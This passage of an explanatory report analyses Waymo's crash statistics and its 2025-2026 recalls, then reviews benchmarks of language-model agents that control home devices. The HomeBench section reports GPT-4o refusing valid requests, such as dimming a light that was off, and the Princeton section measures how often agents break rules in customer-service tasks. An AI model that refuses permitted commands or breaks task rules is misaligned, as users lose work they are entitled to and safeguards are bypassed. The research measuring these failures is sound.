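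Both analyses rely on Waymo's own mileage figures because the United States does not require companies to report mileage. If Waymo overstated its mileage by 10%, the result would change little. The lack of data from its competitors is a greater problem. Most of them publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report mileage monthly by location.

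Jang compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. Across all companies between 2021 and 2024, the share of driverless cars' crashes that involved a single vehicle was about a fifth to a half of the share for human drivers. The same was true of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, though that result depends more on whether the language model classified the crashes correctly. These findings are consistent with Waymo's data, in which intersection and single-vehicle crashes show the largest reductions. Jang's comparison can't establish that driverless cars crash less often, because a fleet that had more crashes of every other kind would show the same pattern.

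### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of driverless cars in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be an average of 1.1 fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles and a 33% chance of none, so the clean record is weak evidence that driverless cars have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers.

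Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths in its later miles, because it considers them too few for a statistically significant comparison. It counts fatal crashes as serious, so at most about three of the crashes it has classified can have been fatal. At the IIHS's rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in one fatal crash or none, the 95% upper bound on their rate would be below the human rate. With two, it would be slightly above. This comparison is rough because the IIHS rate covers a wider area and earlier years. Waymo's much lower rate of serious crashes makes it likely that its cars also kill fewer people, but its published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

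### Average drivers and older cars

The benchmark includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider the average driver a legitimate baseline but say that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo says it cannot calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Despite the missing data, we can compare Waymo with a benchmark considerably stricter than the average driver by using assumptions that are deliberately harsh on Waymo. Kalra and Paddock cite federal figures in which alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If we assume that these shares apply to all injury crashes and never overlap, and that removing these drivers eliminates their crashes but none of their miles, the benchmark for serious crashes falls from 0.21 to about 0.10 per million miles.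 Waymo would still have nearly 90% fewer serious crashes than this benchmark. With the benchmark for all injury crashes lowered in the same way, it would have about 62% fewer.

Human drivers also have older cars on average, often without automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims allow a comparison with newer cars. Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurance companies, counted liability claims, in which other people seek payment for damage or injury. Jang (2026) cites their results in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. In 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for injury. Property damage claims were 88% less frequent, and injury claims 92% less frequent, than for all human-driven cars in the same areas. Compared with the newest of those cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, they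 were 86% and 90% less frequent.

Based on the injury figures, ordinary cars would be expected to have about 25 claims over that distance and the newest cars 20, so better vehicles explain only a small part of the difference. Insurance claims also do not depend on whether anyone called the police, but they mostly leave out crashes in which the other driver was clearly at fault. In addition, Waymo took part in the study, and two claims are a very small sample.

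### Empty cars and uneven risks

Empty cars lower Waymo's injury rate because they have no occupants to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS count, 31 involved empty cars, and these were much less likely to injure anyone. In Jang's comparison, 44% of crashes with passengers in the driverless car caused an injury, compared with 28% of all driverless crashes. Raising Waymo's injury rate in the same proportion would bring it to about 1.04 per million miles, still 72% below the benchmark. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes.

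Having fewer people in the car to injure is also a real benefit, as long as empty cars do not add too much traffic. At Waymo's injury rates, injury crashes would increase only if each mile driven by a person were replaced by more than five robotaxi miles, including empty trips between passengers.

A low average can hide a risk that has moved from one group to another. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list post, Koopman argues that public acceptance depends on such transfers and on negligent driving, as well as on the overall failure rate. If a fleet halved injuries to passengers but doubled them among cyclists, total injuries might fall, yet cyclists would have good reason to object. Waymo's figures show no sign of such a transfer, with 9 injury crashes involving cyclists where human drivers would have had 65, and 7 involving pedestrians instead of 93. The IIHS data include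 only three cyclist crashes, too few to confirm this for cyclists, since the true number could be anywhere from 62% fewer than for human drivers to almost four times as many.

Waymo has improved least on rear-end collisions. Its cars were in 88 that caused injuries, against 169 expected, and those 88 were almost half of all its injury crashes. In most rear-end crashes, the other vehicle hits the Waymo. The IIHS counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another driver rear-ended a Waymo, and two in which a Waymo rear-ended another vehicle. Waymo's software can't make the driver behind pay attention, though it can avoid braking harder than necessary.

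Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody, such as the traffic violations behind Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026.

### Many versions, one record

Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions. It defends this by noting that recent miles make up most of the total, and that safety researchers have long grouped different makers' braking systems together. Jang's insurance paper treats each release as a sudden change in the risk an insurer covers, whereas a population of human drivers changes slowly.

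How quickly Waymo would notice a bad update depends on the type of crash. At 4 million miles a week, its cars have about 2.7 injury crashes a week. If an update doubled that, the increase would probably become clear within a month or two. Serious crashes happen about once every 23 weeks. If an update doubled their frequency, to about one every 11 weeks, it could take years to distinguish the increase from bad luck, and the pooled rate would still look excellent during that time.

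Insurers handle sparse data of this kind with credibility weighting. They estimate a city's crash rate by combining its own record with the average for all cities, and give the local record more weight as it grows. If a city has 2 crashes per million miles, the overall average is 5 and the local record gets a weight of 0.3, the estimate is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1 crashes per million miles. Jang applied a version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities. The local weights were between 0.12 and 0.46, so the estimates relied more on the overall average than on each city's own record. A city that Waymo has just entered has no local record, so its estimate would rely entirely on that average.

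Before each release, Waymo uses a *safety case* to help decide whether its cars are safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The crash record then serves as a check on whether the argument was right, but Waymo doesn't claim that the record shows the cars are safe enough.

### What simulation can add

A simulator can test a new version before it reaches the road, and can make rare dangers happen more often. If another driver cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, a simulator can make this happen every 10 miles and count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. On average, this gives the same estimated crash rate with far fewer simulated miles.

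The weighted estimate is only as accurate as the assumed frequency of dangerous cut-ins. If they happen three times as often as assumed, the true rate of crashes they cause is about three times the estimate, and running the simulator for longer will not reveal the error. Similarly, when the 3/n rule is applied to a billion simulated miles without a crash, it gives a tight bound on the crash rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate on the road.

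Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TeraSim*, describe a traffic simulator from the University of Michigan that makes dangerous events more frequent in this way. They say the technique can speed up crash-rate estimates by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. They tested Autoware, a free driving program that researchers use, in about 6,000 runs that took 936 hours of computing. It crashed once every 240 miles. They put the human rate at one crash in about 540,000 miles, so Autoware crashed about 2,000 times as often.

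The test covered only the planning of the car's movements, not a complete car, because the simulator gave Autoware the exact position of every nearby object and the state of every traffic light. Errors by cameras or lidar would probably have made the result worse. The paper gives no confidence interval for the rate. The human figure is close to the national rate for police-recorded crashes, which counts a collision between two cars once and leaves out minor bumps. Counting each vehicle involved would reduce the ratio to roughly 1,300, and excluding minor contacts could reduce it further. Such corrections would probably not eliminate a gap this large, but they would invalidate a comparison between two good systems that differed by 20%.

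The simulator was more informative about how crashes happen. In one run, a car cut in front of Autoware, which braked to a stop and then pulled away so slowly that the car behind ran into it. Sun and colleagues note that tests built around a single prepared hazard tend to miss such sequences. Engineers can correct this behaviour without knowing exactly how often it would happen on a real road.

Waymo has used simulation to study deaths, which its road data are too sparse to measure. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the test included only crashes that human drivers had caused or failed to avoid, so it could not reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause. One example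 of such a crash is the Cruise car that dragged a woman along the road. To reproduce it, a simulator would have needed a person under the car, a lidar that could not detect her and the mislabelled lane on the map.

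## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026 and whether repairs hold

Most of the faults behind Waymo's recent recalls hurt nobody, so its crash record barely reflects them. A company must file a recall report with NHTSA when it finds a safety defect in its vehicles. Waymo owns its fleet and fixes the software over the network, without sending cars to a dealer and sometimes before it files the report. The recall of December 2025 was its fourth in two years, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, and at least four more followed in 2026. Earlier recalls concerned cars that mispredicted the movement of a towed vehicle or responded badly to poles, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

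Reliability engineers organise repairs as a *corrective-action loop*, in which someone reports a failure, analysts look for the cause, engineers correct it, and the team verifies that the failures have stopped. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every software change as a repair, so that engineers can compare the failure rate before and after it. Waymo's filings let readers follow three faults through this loop.

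### School buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles when, in August 2025, the company released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Each feature was reasonable on its own, but according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the combination sometimes led a car that had stopped for a school bus to calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

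The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September Waymo's monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency began investigating on 17 October because of media reports. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, completing the first three steps of the loop in eight weeks.

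The violations continued. The Austin school district documented 19, including one in which a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road. At least five came after Waymo assured the district it had fixed the problem. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, but that can't explain what happened in January.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a bus that was picking up children in Austin. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). This event fits the recall's description of the defect but not its explanation of the cause. Waymo had corrected one reason for passing a stopped bus, but this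 time the reason was the assistant's mistake. A stricter rule could keep the car waiting whenever the software detects active signals or the assistant reports them, though this would cause some needless delays.

Waymo's recall report lists 12 citations linked to the fault, the last on 14 November. The list includes only violations that Waymo attributed to the cause it had repaired. It therefore suggests that the repair fixed that cause, but it can't show whether cars still passed school buses illegally for other reasons. When NHTSA requested Waymo's records in December 2025, it defined the failure as passing a school bus that had its stop arm out, was about to load children, or had nearly finished loading them, regardless of the cause.

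On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the recall remedy was adequate. The agency said most of the school bus incidents had happened after November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

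The citation record gives that reply some support. The 12 citations came within about seven weeks, or roughly 1.65 a week. At that rate, the roughly 20 weeks of school between the start of April and 9 November would have brought about 33 citations, but there were none. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference. Citations still undercount violations, since a camera or a police officer has to record the car and somebody has to act on it. According to Education Week (2026), Waymo's safety chief said in January that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. If that meant at least 2,000, and the autumn was similar, the original fault led to at most one citation per 1,200 encounters.

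NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 collision in Santa Monica in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. NHTSA said it would examine how the cars are meant to behave near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, including whether they keep to the speed limit.

### Freeway work zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. At the launch, Pierre Kreitmann, one of its engineering directors, noted that freeway collisions are more severe because of the speed, and that construction and police activity can be different there (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Construction and police activity both caused trouble within a year.

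| Dates in 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned work zones in Phoenix, past ramp closure signs | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, installed new software from 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
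| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries into closed lanes | Narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more entries | Narrowed them further on 10 and 11 November, then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide |

The April entries looked like a problem of missing information, because the closures were planned and signposted. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that in May the cars either failed to recognise the work zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. For example, a car steering away from a slow lorry might treat a gap between cones as safer. The June software recognised work zones better, ranked them above other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a work zone. The recall covered 3,871 cars.

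The problem recurred on 5 November, when three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass police who were running a *traffic break*, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, often so that a crew can clear the road ahead. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

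California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and corrections made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban stays until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. On 19 November Waymo filed recall 26E086, covering 4,488 cars. The recall still had no final remedy on 30 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

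Verification was the weak point, because Waymo returned to the freeways nine days after it began installing the new software, and even a long quiet period afterwards would have proved little. The June report has entries for three dates in roughly the first 27 weeks of freeway service. If the repair had no effect and such dates kept occurring at the same rate, there would still be about a 1 in 5 chance of none in the 14 weeks between 25 June and 1 October, when the next count begins.

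Waymo could gather evidence faster by sending cars with safety drivers past closures every night. To show that a car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 passes without an entry. Nearly all of these would have to be at different closures, because fifty cars that pass the same cones with the same software repeat much the same test.

### Police hand signals

On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic by hand at a junction in Austin signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from the car. Once the junction looked clear, the car drove on and collided with a vehicle that had been out of view, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

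Waymo found that its software did not reliably retain an officer's command while the officer was out of view, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong based on the recall filings. Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe, where it detected the pedestrian but discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

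A federal crash report that appears to describe the same collision lists the Waymo's speed as 8 mph and reports no injuries, although both vehicles needed towing. Waymo wrote the report's narrative, in which the car stops, waits for cross traffic to clear and enters the junction. The copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) mentions that police were directing traffic, but not that the car had lost sight of an officer who had told it to stop. A researcher who sorted crashes by such narratives, as Jang did with a language model, would probably classify this one as an ordinary junction collision.

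Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the collision, compared with eight weeks for the school bus fault. It filed recall 26E087, also for 4,488 cars, on 19 November, after the repair was complete. Waymo says it knows of no other collision linked to the fault.

A single collision gives almost no basis for estimating the failure rate before the repair, so waiting for another is a poor way to verify that the repair works. It would be better to test the car on a closed course, where engineers could have an actor signal it to stop, hide him behind a van for varying lengths of time and record when the car moves. They would also have to decide how long a command should last, because dropping it after two seconds is dangerous, but a car that keeps obeying it indefinitely will block the junction after the officer has left.

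### Repairing the software or restricting where it drives

A company can also respond to a fault by keeping its cars away from the conditions that cause it, without changing their software. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected possibly impassable floodwater on a 40 mph road and slowed down but did not stop. Waymo responded the same day by adding weather restrictions and changing its maps so that its cars would avoid fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In its reply, NHTSA (2026) treated these limits as interim, marked the recall "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report.

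Limiting the conditions in which cars may drive is fast, and a complete ban on freeway driving is easy to verify because location records show whether any car has been on a freeway. Partial restrictions are less dependable. Waymo introduced its first flood restrictions in April, but its cars still entered flooded streets, and it suspended service in Georgia and Texas in May. Its change of 6 November was meant to keep cars out of closed freeway lanes, but three more entered them on 9 November. These restrictions work only if Waymo knows where the floods or closures are. Road agencies can announce planned roadworks in advance, but traffic breaks happen without notice.

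Restrictions also make progress harder to measure. If every entry happens on a freeway and the cars stop using freeways, entries fall to zero even if the software hasn't improved. Engineers therefore have to compare failures per freeway mile or, better, per closure encountered. Waymo has published neither figure. It reported 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet was larger in the autumn, so the rate per mile may have fallen a lot, but it may have hardly changed if restrictions kept the cars off freeways for part of the time.

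### Whether Waymo's cars are becoming more reliable

If each repair removes a fault and adds no new ones, failures should become rarer over time. To test for such reliability growth, engineers need a model that separates a real trend from luck. Pan and colleagues demonstrated one on the California disengagements, the occasions when a test car left autonomous mode. The data run from December 2017 to November 2019, when the cars still had safety drivers, so they say nothing about Waymo's current software. For each company, the model is

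expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × exp(α + βt)

Here α sets the initial rate per mile and β is the trend. A negative β means the rate falls by the same percentage every month. For Waymo the best estimate of β was −0.021, so the estimated rate fell by about 2.1% each month (exp(−0.021) ≈ 0.979). Over the 23 months from the first to the last, that compounds to a fall of about 38%.

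Some of this could be luck. In the simplest version of the model, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a given rate. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its average, so with about nine disengagements a month, chance alone would typically move Waymo's count up or down by three (the square root of nine). On this assumption, the standard error of β, the typical size of its chance error, was 0.011. The 95% confidence interval ran from about −0.043 to 0.001, which just includes zero, so the evidence for improvement was borderline.

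The variance of Waymo's actual counts around the trend was 2.03 times what the Poisson distribution predicts. Pan and colleagues suggest that disengagements may have clustered in certain months or that the mix of cars and routes changed. Whatever the reason, the standard error has to be multiplied by the square root of 2.03, which raises it to 0.016. The interval then runs from about −0.052 to 0.010, which is compatible with anything from a 70% fall to a 27% rise over the 23 months.

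Cruise's improvement of about 7% a month remained after the same correction, yet in 2023 one of its cars dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. Disengagements can't reveal a fault that appears only after a rare kind of collision.

The freeway entries would need a much larger correction because they came in batches. Treating each date in April and May as one batch gives sizes of 1, 5 and 7. For batches that arrive at random, the ratio of variance to average is the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes:

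(1² + 5² + 7²) / (1 + 5 + 7) = 75 / 13 ≈ 5.8

The 13 entries therefore carry about as much statistical information as two or three independent ones. This estimate is rough because there are only three batches, but treating the entries as 13 separate events would lead to far too much confidence in any trend.

### One program in thousands of cars

The entries come in batches partly because the cars share a program. If 100 human drivers pass a closure and each has a 1% chance of misreading it, on average one drives in. Suppose instead that 100 robotaxis pass each closure, all running a program that misreads 1% of closures. At 99 out of 100 closures, none enters, and at the other one, all of them do. The average is still one car per closure, but the road crew at that one closure has to deal with 100 cars in a night.

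Sharing a program has an equally large advantage, because Waymo can in principle send one correction to every car overnight, whereas a person who learns to recognise a closure improves only their own driving. In practice, the June software took 13 days to reach all 3,871 cars and the school bus correction took 12, since updating a fleet in stages lets a company stop if the new version causes problems. The school bus fault itself came from an earlier update that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do.

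Staged releases catch common faults better than rare ones. If Waymo had first tried the August 2025 release on 5% of its cars, those cars would have received about one school bus citation in 12 weeks, assuming the rate the whole fleet later reached. Monitoring that also catches violations without a citation, as Waymo's did on 22 September, would reveal the fault sooner. But when the new version contains a safety repair, a long trial leaves the other 95% of the fleet with the old fault.

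### What the absence of collisions proves

Waymo calls its latest recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. It reports no collisions from the freeway entries of October and November or from the school bus fault in its 2025 recall, and its crash rate is well below the human average. Human drivers aren't good at stopping for school buses either. On 12 January, five ordinary passenger cars passed the Austin bus, as did one Waymo. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass stopped school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give the figures, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

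Waymo adds that a car passing a school bus can still detect and avoid people, which provides a second layer of protection. But children and road workers behave differently when they expect traffic to have stopped, and a crew behind cones may be standing in the lane with their backs to traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, doubts that the car at the traffic break would have hit anyone, but he also worries about a car on a road that workers or police believe is closed.

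Waymo's filings describe 24 freeway entries in 2026, which is also too few to be reassuring. Even if none of them ended in a collision, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3/24, so as many as one entry in eight could lead to a collision. The true rate is probably much lower, since the cars are good at avoiding obstacles. But the upper bound would be even higher if it accounted for entries that happened in batches, because seven cars passing the same empty roadworks show little about what would happen if the crew were there.

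## Software agents that operate devices, and the Princeton reliability measurements

Waymo equips and maintains every car its software drives, but a *language-model agent* in a home may have to operate dozens of devices its developers have never tested. Such an agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It plans the steps towards a goal and uses other software to carry them out. If someone tells it to get the house ready for the night, it might lock the doors, turn down the heating and check that the oven is off.

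The model produces only text. A program sends it the request along with a list of the rooms, the devices in them, their current settings and the commands they accept. The model replies with a line such as `master_bedroom.light.set_brightness(50)`. Another program reads that line, finds the device and sends it the command. The device's electronics then switch a current or turn a motor. If the model writes "unlock" instead of "lock", the mistake is harmless until the second program passes it on, usually within a second. An agent can operate a factory machine in the same way if the machine accepts commands over a network.

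Text from outsiders, such as an email or web page the agent reads, can also trigger device commands. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security* points out that agents fail even without an attacker.

### Impossible and mixed commands

People sometimes ask a smart home for things it cannot do, because they misspeak or forget which room has the air purifier. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested how 13 language models handle such requests. The researchers built 100 virtual homes with at least 47 devices each and generated more than 170,000 instructions. When an instruction named a device or function that did not exist, the model was supposed to return an error. Some instructions mixed possible and impossible requests. The table shows how often two of the models, both from OpenAI, got the whole instruction right. The "examples" are four sample instructions with correct answers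 that the researchers added to the prompt.

| Type of instruction | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, with examples | o3-mini, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device, possible | 47% | 74% | 84% |
| One device, impossible | 79% | 87% | 88% |
| Several devices, all possible | 14% | 46% | 58% |
| Several devices, all impossible | 0% | 62% | 64% |
| Several devices, mixed | 2% | 23% | 38% |

Scores on mixed instructions are low largely because each instruction contains about six operations on average, and one error makes the whole instruction fail. On a score that gives partial credit, o3-mini reached 86%. If it had an independent 86% chance of getting each operation right, it would complete about 39% of the instructions without an error, which is almost exactly its actual rate.

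GPT-4o's 0% may partly reflect the format of its answers, since its partial-credit score on the same instructions was 55%. A model would get a similar result if it refused each instruction once but the answer key listed a separate refusal for each device. In a real house, that difference would do no harm.

Li and colleagues also sorted GPT-4o's errors by type. In about 34% of the failures, the command was in the wrong format, for example with quotation marks that the answer key did not have. In 28%, the model rejected a valid request. It refused to set a bedroom light to 50% because the light was off, which is a nuisance with a lamp but could be dangerous if someone wanted to turn off an oven. The largest group, at 43%, consisted of cases where the model overlooked something in the list of devices. (The shares add up to more than 100% because one instruction can contain several errors.)

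Some of these oversights are easy to guard against. When GPT-4o tried to turn on an air purifier that did not exist, an ordinary program could have checked the device list and rejected the command. That check would not catch a command sent to the wrong device if that device exists. In one published example, someone asks for a lower volume on the balcony, and both GPT-4o and the answer key adjust a player in the living room, though this may be a misprint.

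Making a model refuse more often does not necessarily improve it. The researchers tried to shorten the prompt by including only the rooms that seemed relevant to the request. The search often chose the wrong rooms, leaving out information the model needed for about three quarters of single-device instructions. Because the model often had no record of the requested device, it got better at rejecting impossible requests but worse at carrying out possible ones.

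These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. A small model that the team trained on HomeBench's data beat GPT-4o on every type of instruction, though it still completed fewer than 70% of those that involved several possible devices or a mixture. The devices were simulated, so a correct line of text counted as success, whereas a real lock can jam even after receiving the correct command.

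HomeBench also leaves out ambiguous requests. If a house has two heaters and someone says "turn off the heater", the agent should ask which one. The benchmark's format allows only a command or an error, so an agent that asked would fail.

### What a single success rate hides

HomeBench reports how often a model succeeds, but not whether it would succeed again on the same instruction. Suppose two household agents each succeed in 90% of trials across ten tasks. One is erratic and has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the other is predictable and always succeeds on nine tasks but always fails on the tenth, which is setting the burglar alarm.

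If the household gives the erratic agent the same task on eight evenings, the agent has only a 43% chance of succeeding on all eight (0.9^8). The predictable agent locks the doors correctly every evening and never sets the alarm.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton University, measure this difference with *outcome consistency*. They run each task several times, calculate the share of successful runs, p, and average the following score over all tasks:

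outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, and the predictable one scores 1.

The predictable agent is usually easier to make safe. One trial of each task reveals its weakness, and the owner can then set the alarm by hand. The erratic agent has a 59% chance of passing five trials of any given task, so a short test can easily miss the problem, and the owner can't fix it by taking over a single task. The erratic agent's one advantage is that it may succeed on a second try. If its errors are independent, it fails twice in a row only 1% of the time, whereas the predictable agent will never set the alarm however often it tries. But a retry only helps if something detects the error and the first attempt did no damage.

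A high consistency score does not guarantee safety, because an agent that leaves the oven on every night would also score 1. The least accurate agent in the Princeton results succeeded in only 17% of trials but scored 0.80 on outcome consistency, higher than the 0.71 scored by OpenAI's much more accurate GPT-5.5.

Real agents may fail more predictably than the word "unreliable" suggests. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* claims that, on business tasks, a retry tends to produce the same wrong answer and that models from rival companies fail the same tasks in the same way. Toloka sells data and tests to AI developers, so its claim needs independent confirmation. If it is right, having a different company's model check the agent's commands would catch fewer errors than one might expect, because both models would tend to make the same mistakes.

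### Twelve measures and fifteen models

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues took from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Group | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost the same time and money |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the request |
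| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures, plus a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

The Princeton researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, and ran each task five times. They used 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which require web searches, files or calculations. In the other benchmark, τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings or issuing refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the rest.

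Neither benchmark includes a physical device, so applying the results to locks and heaters is an inference. The airline tasks are the closer match because the agent chooses from a fixed list of commands that change a stored record, much as it would change a thermostat setting. But a motor, unlike a database, may fail to carry out a valid command. Errors with physical devices could also cause harm, such as a fire, that is harder to reverse than a wrong refund.

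Consistency was among the weakest areas. Agents often failed at tasks they had already completed under identical conditions, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so they vary more from run to run. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The order can matter a great deal with devices, for example when someone has to cut a machine's power before opening its guard.

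Having only five runs per task makes agents look more consistent than they are. The erratic agent's consistency score would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64, and an agent that succeeds half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) propose statistical methods for evaluating consistency in *Consistency as a Testable Property*.

### Failed tools and reworded requests

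To measure robustness to faults, the researchers made some of the agent's tools time out or return errors, and compared its accuracy with normal conditions:

fault robustness = accuracy with faults / normal accuracy (at most 1)

An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, gives eight of the 15 agents a perfect score after rounding.

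The test may have been too easy. The researchers injected faults into 20% of tool calls, but according to the paper's outline of the code, the testing software automatically retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries would fail only about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent would have received an error on only about 2% of calls.

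Retrying is also riskier with physical devices. Suppose an agent sends a garage door the command "change position", the door starts to close, and the confirmation gets lost. If the agent sends the command again, the door opens and may stay open all night. A command that names the desired result, such as "close", is safe to repeat, so designers of device software can prevent this failure without improving the agent.

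Rewording requests reduced accuracy more than faults did. The researchers had a language model rephrase each request with typos, abbreviations and casual wording while keeping its meaning. Average accuracy on the reworded requests ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 times normal accuracy. This matters in a home, where a parent may ask the agent to lower the heating and a teenager may type "kill the heat pls".

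### Whether an agent knows when it will fail

An agent that could predict its own failures would be much easier to supervise, because it could ask for help only when it needed to. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. *Calibration* is the match between this stated confidence and the actual success rate. To measure it, they grouped tasks by confidence and calculated

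calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in group b − average confidence in group b|

where n_b is the number of tasks in a group and N is the total. For example, suppose an agent states 90% confidence on 50 tasks and succeeds on 45 of them, then states 70% on another 50 and succeeds on only 25. The gaps are 0 and 0.2, so it scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9.

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings don't help anyone decide which commands to check. The researchers therefore also measured *discrimination*, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Ratings assigned at random would give about 0.5.

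Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and average scores on the tracker range from 0.36 to 0.93. Discrimination ranges only from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, which succeeded in 80% of trials, scored 0.54, so its confidence barely distinguished the tasks it failed from those it completed.

The researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence after it had finished the task. By then, a household agent told to unlock a door would already have unlocked it. For the rating to help prevent harm, the agent would have to give it before sending the command, when it would have less information.

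### How severe the violations were

To assess safety, a language model read the record of each task and judged whether the agent had broken any rules, such as a requirement to check a customer's identity. It also rated the severity of any violations. Rabanser and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, much as Pan and colleagues do.

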